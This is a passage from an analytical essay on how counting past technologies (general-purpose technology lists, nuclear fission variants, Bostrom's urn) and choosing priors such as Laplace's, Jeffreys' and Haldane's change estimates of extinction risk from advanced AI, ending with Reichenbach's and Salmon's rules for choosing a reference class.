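Someone who distrusts their own list can use a published one. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants onwards. In a review of the book, Joel Mokyr (2006) wondered why the wheel and the engine qualified when the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing did not. He also doubted that "factory production" was specific enough to count as a technique. He thought such disputes were inevitable and agreed with the book that definitions matter less than what one does with them. Other economists accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution.

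The list of 24 technologies was compiled to explain long-run economic growth. It includes six of the ten entries on the sample list, some under other names: farming, printing, steam power, electricity, genetic engineering and the internet. It leaves out fire, gunpowder, synthetic chemicals and nuclear fission. It also includes lean production, a way of running factories with little waste, which may well belong on a list meant to explain growth. But anyone who used the 24 as a record of the dangers humanity has survived would count lean production and omit the hydrogen bomb.

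*The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) provides a longer list, with figures on the spread of 104 technologies in 161 countries over about 200 years. Economists had found that most differences in living standards between countries came from productivity, and Comin and Hobijn wanted to know how much of the productivity differences came from the technologies that countries used. Their total is close to the "hundred major inventions" in Alexander's reconstruction of Cowen, so a reader could mistake their list for the one Alexander never supplied.

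Comin and Hobijn's dataset would be a poor list for counting the technologies humanity has survived. Health care accounts for 44 of its 104 entries, including hospital beds, Caesarean sections and hernia operations. Ships account for ten because the dataset measures five categories (sailing ships, steamships, motor ships, steam and motor ships combined, and all ships) by both number and tonnage. Railways account for five entries and steelmaking for seven, but there are no weapons or nuclear reactors. Comin and Hobijn deliberately defined technology as broadly as possible and left users to choose the entries that suited their question.

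Encyclopedia timelines of historic inventions can run to hundreds of entries. Their compilers choose inventions of lasting importance, a criterion that has the advantage of including weapons. But knowledge of early inventions depends on what archaeologists have found, and stone tools survive much better than rope or baskets. A timeline with many more entries after 1800 therefore reflects better records as well as faster invention.

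Patents give the largest count, with ten million issued by 2018 in the United States alone. A patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention, and examiners check whether the invention is new, useful and non-obvious. A company may hold hundreds of patents on one product, and many others that it never uses. American law also forbids patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons, so the count leaves out one of the technologies that matter most.

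The longest of these lists is about 400,000 times as long as the shortest. Someone who cites ten million safe inventions and someone who cites 24 are largely describing the same history, so neither number can measure the strength of the evidence.

### What one ball is in Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, mostly white and some grey, but no black ones. Bostrom and van der Merwe attribute this to luck in *How vulnerable is the world?*.

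In terms of Bostrom's urn, the argument from survived technologies is that people have drawn many balls without finding a black one, so the next is unlikely to be black. Making this argument requires knowing how many balls people have drawn. Bostrom wrote that the balls represent possible ideas, discoveries and inventions, but a single technology can involve all three at different times. The atomic bomb could count as one ball or three, because the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in uranium at the end of 1938, and the Manhattan Project built a bomb by 1945.

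The colour is no easier to determine. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a nuclear explosive had been easy to make from common materials. In reality a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes an industrial effort that few groups other than governments can manage. He argued that without that obstacle the discovery of fission would have been a black ball, because in any large population a few people would want to use such a weapon. The two worlds share the same physical principle and function but differ in how hard the weapon is to make, and therefore in who can make it.

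If someone now found a cheap way to enrich uranium, it would be hard to say whether they had invented a new technology or made an existing one more dangerous. Inventions can also make earlier ones safer. Faster vaccine production, for instance, lowers the danger from engineered viruses.

Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on what counts as one technology, although arguments from humanity's survival so far do. His formal statement, which the critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes, concerns "a set of capabilities" that would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changed how it governs itself. He needs only the possibility that such a set exists.

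The claim that humanity has been lucky is more sensitive to how technologies are counted, because it depends on the number of draws. If one ball in 1,000 is black, the chance of ten clean draws is 99%, but the chance of 10,000 clean draws is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who says that humanity has been lucky therefore needs to explain what counts as one ball, as does someone who says that it has been safe.

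### Lumping and splitting nuclear fission

Nuclear fission is one entry on the sample list, but it could easily be split into four: the fission bomb, the thermonuclear bomb, the power reactor and the missile submarine. A thermonuclear bomb uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The first full-scale test, in 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. American submarines carrying nuclear missiles began patrols in 1960.

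The table shows how the division affects the count if extinction is the threshold, again assuming that half of all technologies capable of ending humanity would do so within 100 years of first use. The fission bomb then counts as 0.43 of a finished trial, the thermonuclear bomb as 0.40 and the missile submarine as 0.37. The power reactor counts as a full trial because nobody has a credible account of how a reactor accident could end humanity, even one as damaging as Chernobyl.

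| Entries on the list | Finished trials | What the division assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.43 | All uses of fission are one trial, and the weapons settle its result |
| Nuclear weapons, power reactors | 1.43 | Purpose matters, so reactors can be safe even if weapons are not |
| Fission bombs, thermonuclear bombs, power reactors | 1.83 | A large enough jump in destructive power makes a new technology |
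| Fission bombs, thermonuclear bombs, power reactors, missile submarines | 2.20 | A new way to deliver a weapon is a new technology |

The credit for nuclear technology grows about fivefold from the top row to the bottom, even though the history since 1945 is the same in every row.

It is reasonable to count reactors and weapons separately, since a reactor accident and a nuclear war are different kinds of event, but reactors can also produce material for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Someone who thinks reactors matter mainly because they help more countries acquire weapons would keep reactors and weapons in one entry, or at least refuse to count the reactor as a finished trial.

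There is also a good argument for separating the two kinds of bomb. The few fission bombs in existence in the late 1940s could have destroyed many cities but almost certainly not humanity. If so, the serious risk of extinction began only with the much larger arsenals that followed, and the split should remove credit for surviving instead of adding it. The argument against the split is that every thermonuclear bomb of the usual design contains a fission bomb, and the same leaders decide whether to use either.

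The submarine is the weakest candidate for a separate entry. It usually runs on a reactor and carries missiles with thermonuclear warheads, so it contains most of the other entries. It may also have made the world safer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom worried about military technologies that increase the advantage of striking first. Missile submarines tend to reduce that advantage, because they are hard to find and can retaliate after an attack. If that is their main effect, they are safeguards that helped humanity survive the bomb, and it would be a mistake to list them as another danger it survived.

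### How a hundred entries can carry the evidence of ten

If Kennedy and Khrushchev had gone to war in October 1962, fission bombs, thermonuclear bombs and long-range missiles could all have caused a catastrophe in the same week. They avoided war, so a list that counts these technologies separately includes three survivals that all come from one peaceful outcome. Entries that share a mechanism and the same safeguards are not separate evidence, because whatever saved humanity from one also saved it from the others.

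To see how much this can matter, suppose a list has 100 entries in ten families, each with ten variants of one technology. The variants in a family work the same way and rely on the same safeguards, so either all of them are safe or all of them end in disaster. Suppose also that each family has a 10% chance of being disastrous.

- If the 100 entries were independent, each with a 10% chance of disaster, a clean record would have a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Anyone who saw one could safely rule out a 10% risk.
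- Since the entries really stand or fall in families, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A clean record is then unsurprising, and a 10% risk remains quite plausible.

The 100 clean entries provide exactly as much evidence as ten, because after checking one variant in a family, checking the other nine adds nothing new.

Real variants are seldom so closely tied. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people in the same household, who tend to give similar answers, and they correct for it with a formula that the American statistician Leslie Kish made standard. If *n* is the number of entries, *m* is the number in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants in the same family, the effective number of entries is

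*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 100 entries in families of ten, a correlation of 1 gives ten effective entries, as in the example. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 18, and 0.1 gives about 53. Kish's formula concerns the precision of averages, so it is only a rough guide for a disaster that has never happened. Still, it suggests that even a weak correlation between variants can cut the effective number of entries by about half.

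Comin and Hobijn's dataset is a real example of many entries falling into few groups. Of its 104 entries, 101 fall into eight sectors, such as health, transport and textiles, and the other three are electricity, computers and the internet. If all the technologies in a sector shared the same outcome, the dataset would hold eleven independent trials. That count is too low, because a pesticide and a milking machine are both in agriculture but share no obvious way of harming anyone. Counting all 104 is far too high, since passenger journeys by rail and passenger-kilometres by rail measure the same trains. The effective number is somewhere in between, and finding it means working out how each entry could cause harm.

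One can test a pair of entries by imagining that one is about to cause a disaster and asking how much this should raise the estimated risk from the other. News that thermonuclear weapons were about to destroy civilisation would sharply raise the estimate for missile submarines, so the two are nearly the same evidence. Similar news about an engineered virus would barely change the estimate for printing. These answers depend on the inside view, as does the judgement about which records are still open.

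A defender of a longer count can use the same test. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and they differ in their command systems, rivals and launch rules. Decades of restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union do not guarantee restraint between India and Pakistan, so each rivalry provides some evidence of its own. If safeguards have prevented catastrophe so far, dividing nuclear weapons by who controls them makes more sense than dividing them by type of warhead. This would replace the single entry "nuclear fission" with several. The rivalries are still connected, however, because governments copy one another's methods and a war between two of them could draw in others.

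Anyone estimating the risk from advanced AI has to divide it by the same rule they used for past technologies. Suppose a count of ten past families leads to an estimated 10% chance of disaster for the next family, and a count of their 100 variants leads to 1% for the next variant. The 1% covers only one variant, and advanced AI, divided as finely as the old technologies, would be about ten variants, perhaps from different developers or with different designs and uses. If these were independent, the chance that at least one ended in disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is almost the original 10%. If they were so alike that either all or none would end in disaster, they would form one family, and the relevant record would be the ten past families, not the 100 variants.

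## Turning the count into a probability

A formula that turns the count into a probability for advanced AI should give a fairly large value after a short clean record and a small one after a long clean record, but never zero. The two standard formulas take only the number of safe cases as input, so the earlier choices about thresholds, open records and grain affect the result through that number.

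### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the older formula, the rule of succession, in 1774. Arbital's online explainer *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives it using an example about billiard balls, and the same reasoning works for technologies.

Suppose someone rolls a ball across a table and marks where it stops. The mark stands for the greatest danger humanity can withstand, which nobody knows. Each technology is another ball rolled in the same way, and it ends humanity if it stops beyond the mark. Ten balls have stopped short. The ten balls and the mark are eleven points in a row, with the mark furthest away, so the next ball can stop in any of twelve places: before all the points, in one of the ten gaps between them, or beyond the mark. These places are equally likely because all the balls are rolled in the same way. Only the last is fatal,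 so the chance that the next technology ends humanity is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

The usual derivation starts with an unknown chance *p* that any given technology ends humanity. Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being what someone believes before seeing the evidence. The steps are:

1. If we knew *p*, the chance of surviving *n* technologies would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
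2. Averaged over all values of *p*, this chance is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of surviving *n* + 1 technologies is 1/(*n* + 2).
4. Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next technology is safe, given that *n* were safe. This is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which leaves 1/(*n* + 2) for disaster.

The result is an average over many possible values of *p*. After ten safe technologies, the uniform prior still leaves a 31% chance that *p* is above 10% and a 9% chance that it is above 20%.

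Laplace's best-known example was the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow. The rule is meant for people who know only the record, and Laplace added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident.

### The Jeffreys prior

Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary observations from before history began, one safe and one fatal. After ten real survivals, one of the twelve observations is fatal. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) uses these "virtual" observations to compare priors. The report, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, is about when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the mathematics is the same.

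The Jeffreys prior is equivalent to starting with half a safe observation and half a fatal one. The chance that the next technology is fatal is then 0.5/(*n* + 1). Compared with the uniform prior, it puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and near 1. As Davidson explains, this reflects the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

| Safe cases | Rule of succession | Jeffreys prior |
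|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The Jeffreys figure is roughly half of Laplace's in every row. We cannot determine from the record which is right, because people who agree about every technology on the list can still start from different priors. But the length of the list matters much more than the choice of formula. Going from 10 entries to 1,000 cuts the estimate more than eightyfold, and counting the ten million American patents would cut it to about one in ten million.

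The correction for open records has a smaller effect. If nuclear fission and genetic engineering count only as partial trials, the sample list contains about 8.7 trials, and the estimates rise to 9.3% and 5.2%.

### Freitas-Groff's count of threatening inventions

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), used a count of this kind as one of several ways to estimate the risk from superhuman AGI. He started from an online timeline of historic inventions and kept those for which he could construct a story about how they might cause something like extinction. This narrowed the class by excluding inventions such as the wheel and the hospital bed. He then applied the Jeffreys prior to three counts.

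He grouped the inventions into fairly distinct categories for the first count and counted them one by one for the second. For the third, he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening. The table gives his results for extinction within ten years of a new threatening invention, along with the numbers of cases his formula implies.

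| What he counted | Cases implied | Chance of extinction | His "99th percentile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of threatening inventions | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Single threatening inventions | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Past technologies, judged by the share that seem threatening today | 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

The first two rows cover the same inventions over the same timeline, but one divides them more finely, so the estimates differ by a factor of about nine.

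His estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years are slightly higher, at 5.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%, even though one would expect the record to look the same at 10 and 50 years. This is probably because recent inventions have completed ten years but not fifty, so fewer count. The implied number of single inventions falls from 91 to 81.

The figures in the last column are confidence limits, although Freitas-Groff calls them 99th percentiles. Each is the risk per case at which a clean record would have only a 1% chance. For example, if each of ten categories had a 37% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. This calculation doesn't use the Jeffreys prior. Under that prior, the true 99th percentile for ten cases, the value that *p* has only a 1% chance of exceeding, is about 28%.

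Freitas-Groff didn't offer any of these numbers as his best guess. He thought even the 4.5% should perhaps be an upper bound, because the calculation starts from a 50% chance of disaster and leaves out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years humans have survived. He considered the limits in the last column definitely too high. He also noted that the results depend heavily on the prior, since nobody has observed a human extinction.

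### Dividing advanced AI as finely as the past

As with families and variants, the gap between 4.5% and 0.5% nearly disappears if the forecast uses the same units as the record. If advanced AI is comparable to a whole category, it counts as about nine inventions, and the Jeffreys prior gives a 4.6% chance that at least one of them ends humanity.

Laplace's rule gives a simpler formula for this. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain, the chance that the next *m* cases are all safe after *n* safe ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

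*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Suppose advanced AI is one technology on the same scale as each of the ten in the sample list. If we split each of those ten into ten smaller technologies, or into a hundred, we have to split AI into the same number.

| Past units | AI units | Risk from one more unit | Risk from all of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.98% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10% | 9.1% |

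The third column falls more than eightyfold, but the last hardly changes. A defender of the argument who moves from ten technologies to a thousand therefore gains no reassurance, provided that they divide AI in the same way. (The formula treats the units as separate evidence, which variants of a single technology are not.)

When technologies are counted at a fine grain, the estimated risk from AI depends almost entirely on the size of AI relative to all past technology. If AI is a hundredth as large, the risk is about 1%. The risk is 9% if AI is a tenth as large, 33% if it is half as large, and 50% if it is equally large. Laplace's rule is therefore much less comforting about the long run than about the next technology. However much humanity has invented without disaster, the rule gives it only an even chance of inventing about as much again without one.

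It's not obvious how to measure this relative size. Ideally, we would measure exposure to danger rather than the number of inventions, the effect on the economy or the amount of research, since a thousand improvements to pottery add little to the danger of extinction. But then someone who decides that AI is a tenth as large as all past technology has already made much of the judgement about AI's danger that the count was supposed to replace.

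### The chance of having survived so far

Matching the grain works less well when the record is short. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Ada treats the decade as one safe trial, and the rule gives her a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats it as ten safe years and gets 10 in 21, or 48%, for the same period.

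The difference comes from their priors. Before looking at the data, Ada gives a quiet decade a chance of 1 in 2, because the uniform prior makes both outcomes of any single trial equally likely. Byron gives a quiet year a chance of 1 in 2, and by the same rule a quiet decade has a chance of only 1 in 11. He began by expecting earthquakes, and ten quiet years have only partly lowered that expectation.

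Counts of technologies contain the same hidden assumption. Under a uniform prior, the chance of surviving *n* technologies is 1/(*n* + 1), as in the second step of the derivation. Someone who counts ten technologies is therefore assuming that humanity had a 9% chance of surviving them all. The chance falls to 1% with 100 technologies and 0.1% with 1,000. Under the Jeffreys prior it falls more slowly, from 18% to 5.6% to 1.8%. Both priors give the first technology on the list, which is fire in the sample list, a 50% chance of ending humanity.

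The stable 8% to 9% in the matched table therefore hides a large disagreement about history. Before we consider any record, Laplace's rule gives AI a 50% chance of ending humanity if we count it as one unit, 91% if we count it as ten and 99% if we count it as a hundred. A finer count gives a higher starting probability but also adds more safe cases, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Davidson found the same fault when he applied the rule to AI research. Counting each year since 1956 as a trial implied that the field started with a 91% chance of producing AGI within ten years. Using two-year trials lowered the figure to 83%, and using monthly trials raised it to 99%. The LessWrong essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues more generally that the rule tends to exaggerate the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50% chance of happening on the first trial.

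This supports Freitas-Groff's suspicion that his estimates are too high. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan had a similar thought in 1847. In a passage that Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, he calculated that if 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. He admitted that this clashes with our intuitions, and explained that the rule uses only the record, so its probabilities are "merely minima", which other knowledge can raise.

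De Morgan was thinking of the knowledge that nature follows regular laws, which gives us more reason to expect a pattern to continue. But knowledge about a technology can also be a reason to doubt that it will. Someone with good reason to think advanced AI is much more dangerous than printing should expect a higher risk than the 4.5% the count gives, so that figure is not an upper bound for them.

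### Haldane's rule

Another odd consequence of Laplace's rule is that it gives no chance to *p* being exactly zero, which would mean that no technology could ever end humanity. In Bostrom's terms, it assumes that the urn contains some black balls. In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that allows *p* to be zero.

The simplest version starts with a 50% chance that the outcome can never happen and a 50% chance that Laplace's uniform prior applies. After *n* safe cases, the chance that the outcome can happen falls to 1/(*n* + 2). If it can happen, the chance that the next case is fatal is 1/(*n* + 2), as before. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 2)², which is 0.7% after ten safe technologies and about 0.01% after a hundred.

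These numbers may appeal to defenders of the argument from survived technologies, but they depend on taking seriously a universal law that no technology can end humanity. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the rule with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to four billion billion without finding an exception, and it could well be true. It's harder to say why there should be such a law about technology. If we give the law a prior probability of 10% instead of 50%, the risk after ten safe cases is just under 4%.

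Haldane's rule also makes the problem of grain worse. With matched units, the estimated risk from AI falls from 0.7% for ten past technologies to 0.09% for a hundred and 0.009% for a thousand. Each extra entry counts as evidence for the supposed law of nature, because under the rival hypothesis about half of all technologies would be fatal. Listing electricity as ten machines instead of one technology would therefore add evidence for the law.

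### Setting the prior on the whole record

One remedy is to set the probability that humanity would survive all its technologies before dividing them into units. Davidson takes this approach to AI research. He suggests, for example, setting the chance of success in the first 20 years of effort at 10%, then choosing the chance per trial to match. Whether the trials are years or months then makes almost no difference.

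To apply this to technologies, we can keep Laplace's one virtual disaster but change the number of virtual safe cases from one to *b*. The chance of surviving *n* technologies is then *b*/(*b* + *n*), and the chance of a disaster in the next *m* is *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*). If we think humanity had a 50% chance of surviving everything so far, *b* must equal *n*. With ten past technologies and AI as the eleventh, the risk from AI is 1/(10 + 10 + 1), or 4.8%. With a hundred past units and ten for AI, it is 10/(100 + 100 + 10), which is also 4.8%, so counting in finer units doesn't change the estimate.

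The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior chance of surviving the whole record. AI counts as a tenth as large as all past technology in the middle columns, and as equally large in the last column.

| Prior chance of surviving so far | Risk from AI before counting the record | Risk after counting it | Risk after counting it, if AI is as large as the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (Laplace's rule with ten technologies) | 50% | 8.3% | 48% |
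| 50% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.99% |

The clean record should change some people's estimates much more than others'. Someone who expected disaster should lower their estimate from 50% to 8.3% in the first row, but someone who always thought survival 90% likely should lower theirs only from 1.1% to 0.99%. The second person can reasonably think the risk from AI is low, but nearly all of their confidence comes from what they believed before counting anything.

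It is hard to choose a number for the first column because there is no record of other civilisations that developed fire, gunpowder and fission, so we cannot look up how many survived. We would have to judge how dangerous each technology was in its time, which is the kind of inside-view work the count was meant to avoid. Davidson had the same difficulty choosing the chance of success on the first trial. In an early sensitivity test, lowering that input from 50% to 1 in 10,000 lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.1%.

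A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post about Davidson's method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" in AI research or to give it a probability. That objection is weaker against a prior on the whole record, because "humanity survives from the first fires until 2026" is at least a clear event, though we may not know how to estimate its probability.

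The method also keeps Laplace's assumption that every unit has the same chance of disaster. If later technologies tend to be more powerful, a long run of safe early ones is weak evidence that the next will be safe. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a related objection to forecasts of AGI, which presumably becomes more likely as technology improves.

### Counting years instead of technologies

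Another remedy is to count years instead of technologies. A year is a clearly defined unit, so this avoids most of the arguments about how finely to divide technologies. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used this approach for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Their model has a constant yearly chance of extinction, *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If *μ* were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treated higher rates as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about 10%, and they concluded that the true rate is probably lower than that. The limit of 1 in 87,000 falls to 1 in 870,000 if the count starts two million years ago, with the origin of the genus *Homo*.

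These limits need no prior, because they come from asking which rates would make humanity's survival very surprising. Freitas-Groff's 37% comes from the same kind of question. This method shows that some rates are too high, but not which of the remaining rates is most probable.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether observation selection could undermine the result. In their simplest model, a species becomes able to study its own past through a single step that occurs at random. If extinction were very common, the few species that reached that step would have done so unusually early and would have a short past to study. A long record therefore remains good evidence of safety, and the limits weaken by less than a factor of two. A long record could stop being evidence if the ability always took a fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years, but they found that implausible.

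They said explicitly that their limits don't cover dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological warfare. Engineered viruses posed no risk to people living 100,000 years ago, so a year from that time can't count as one in which humanity survived that risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that developments of the last century made nuclear weapons possible and expects further breakthroughs to allow even more devastating weapons.

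For technological dangers, one therefore has to choose a starting date. Sevilla and Erdil offer a formula that doesn't depend on how finely we divide time: after *T* years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). Applied to human extinction over the next 50 years, it gives these results:

| Start of the count | Years survived | Chance of extinction in the next 50 years |
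|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.025% |
| Beginning of farming | About 12,000 | 0.4% |
| Newcomen's steam engine, 1712 | 314 | 14% |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 38% |

The highest estimate is about 1,500 times the lowest. Choosing where to start the count is another form of the reference class problem, since each start date puts the next 50 years in a different set of years. The 38% is not a credible forecast either. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, performs poorly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. It gives high answers then because it adds one virtual disaster to the record.

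Even with the right starting date, a count of years treats the arrival of advanced AI as 50 more years like those before it. It gives the same weight to a year in which physicists test the first hydrogen bomb as to a year in which nobody invents anything important. An alternative is to measure exposure by research effort. If research effort doubles every 20 years, the next 20 years will contain as much of it as all of history so far, and Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives a 50% chance of disaster in that time. Defining trials by research effort or computing power instead of calendar years similarly raised Davidson's forecasts of AGI by a factor of two to four. Someone who thinks that danger comes from new inventions rather than the passage of time has reason to prefer research effort as the measure, even though it makes the same clean record much less reassuring.

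## Choosing how broad the class should be

Every formula so far treats the cases in a class as interchangeable, so printing counts as much as nuclear fission. Someone who finds this unreasonable can drop printing and keep dropping entries until only the technologies most like advanced AI remain. Each cut makes the remaining cases more relevant but leaves fewer to learn from.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, describe the same trade-off in life insurance. An insurer estimating a woman's chance of dying within a year has no earlier customer who matches her in every way, so it has to include people who differ from her in age, weight or medical history. Its estimate depends on which differences it accepts.

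A large class makes the estimate less sensitive to chance, but it can still include irrelevant cases. Adding a hundred kitchen utensils to the sample list would cut the Jeffreys estimate from 4.5% to 0.45% without adding any information about dangerous technologies. The cases in a very small class may all be relevant, but the estimate then depends mostly on the prior.

### Narrowing the sample list

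One way to narrow the list is to require the technologies to share one more trait with advanced AI at each step. Three of the ten have a plausible route to human extinction: synthetic chemicals through the loss of the ozone layer, nuclear fission through a war that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and genetic engineering through an engineered pandemic. Synthetic chemicals barely qualify, since the simulation of unregulated CFCs showed severe ozone loss but not extinction. Of these three, only genetic engineering makes things that can spread by themselves, because organisms reproduce, and nothing on the list forms plans.

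| Class | Cases | Jeffreys estimate | With open records as partial trials | Highest risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten technologies | 10 | 4.5% | 5.2% | 26% |
| Those with a plausible route to extinction | 3 | 12.5% | 18% | 63% |
| Those that can also spread by themselves | 1 | 25% | 38% | 95% |
| Those that also form plans | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The fourth column again gives fission and genetic engineering only partial credit. The last column gives the risk per technology at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance. A clean record of three cases does not rule out a risk of 63% per technology, because the chance of surviving all three would be 0.37³, or about 5%.

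The narrower classes may well be more dangerous, but the rise in the estimates at every step is not evidence of it. None of these classes contains a failure, so the Jeffreys estimate depends only on how many cases are left, and any narrowing raises it, whether or not the trait used to narrow the class has anything to do with danger. For example, printing and the internet form a class of two information technologies with an estimate of 16.7%, which is higher than the 12.5% for the class of ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

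The middle rows also depend on the order in which we add the traits. If we started with technologies that can spread by themselves, we could include fire, farming (crops and livestock run wild) and the internet (which carries computer worms) along with genetic engineering. Those four cases give 10%. Requiring both traits leaves only genetic engineering in either order, but someone who stops after one trait can report 10% or 12.5%, and starting from other traits could give other figures.

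### What the 50% means

The 50% in the bottom row comes from the Jeffreys prior with no cases added. The formula would give the same figure for the chance that the first technology that forms plans will end all wars, or that it will fail commercially. It would also give 50% each to extinction, permanent rule by machines and a long and prosperous human future, which add up to 150% even though only one of the three can happen. A critic who quotes the 50% as an estimate of the danger from AI has therefore misread it.

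The essay *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* uses an alien coin of unfamiliar shape to illustrate the difference between ignorance and evidence. Before anyone has tossed it, a person might give each side a 50% chance. After 1,000 tosses, 500 for each side, the person would still say 50%, but only this second answer is based on evidence. Some philosophers therefore prefer to express belief as a range. Before the first toss, the range is 0 to 100%, because for all anyone knows the coin always lands the same way up.

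The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its "weight". Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure it by subtracting the width of the probability range from 1. If the range for each class of technologies runs from zero to the value in the last column of the table, the weights are 0.74 for all ten technologies, 0.37 for three, 0.05 for one and zero for none.

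Learning more about AI can make our estimates about it vaguer. Peden shows how this can happen with an urn of 90 red and 10 blue tickets. Someone about to see a ticket drawn gives blue a chance of 10%. Then they learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where between 20% and 100% of the tickets are blue. They know more about the draw, but their estimate is vaguer. Similarly, classing advanced AI as a technology lets us use the record of past technologies, but adding that it forms plans moves it to a class with no record.

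### Reichenbach's narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". The insurer should therefore narrow Alice's class by age and illness as long as the class still has enough people to give a stable death rate. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule but corrects it to exclude traits that make no difference to the outcome. For example, sorting customers by the last digit of their telephone numbers would make the insurer's classes smaller without improving its estimates.

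How far the rule lets us narrow the sample list depends on what counts as reliable. Suppose we want to rule out a 10% risk per technology, meaning that a clean record would have less than a 5% chance if the risk were that high. That takes 29 independent safe cases, and ruling out a 1% risk takes 299. The sample list has ten, so it is too short even before we narrow it. Splitting the ten into smaller technologies would not help, because variants that share a mechanism and safeguards are not independent.

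Someone who wants only a rough figure could use all ten technologies, or perhaps just the three dangerous ones, but the rule has no standard of reliability for choosing between the two classes. It was made for insurers and doctors, who have large tables and can see the estimate become unstable as they narrow the class.

The rule also gives no answer in cases like Venn's consumptive Englishmen, where two classes have good statistics but their overlap has none. Reichenbach recognised this, and according to Kyburg and Teng (2001), in *Evidential Probability*, the best advice a logician could then give was to gather more data. For advanced AI, that would mean building it and seeing what happened, but people want the estimate to help them decide whether to build it.

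### Salmon's broadest homogeneous class

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. A class is homogeneous if no way of dividing it changes the frequency of the outcome. Tosses of an ordinary coin are homogeneous, since heads is as frequent on Mondays as on Fridays. Adults are not a homogeneous class for lung cancer, because smokers get it more often than non-smokers. Choosing the broadest homogeneous class uses as much data as possible without combining groups in which the outcome's frequency differs.

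If we apply this test to the observed record, all ten technologies form a homogeneous class, because every part of the list has the same extinction frequency of zero. But the class remains homogeneous if we add hospital beds, kitchen utensils and every other invention, or even activities such as card games and weddings, since none of these has ended humanity either. Because the record contains no extinctions, the test allows the class to include everything people have ever done.

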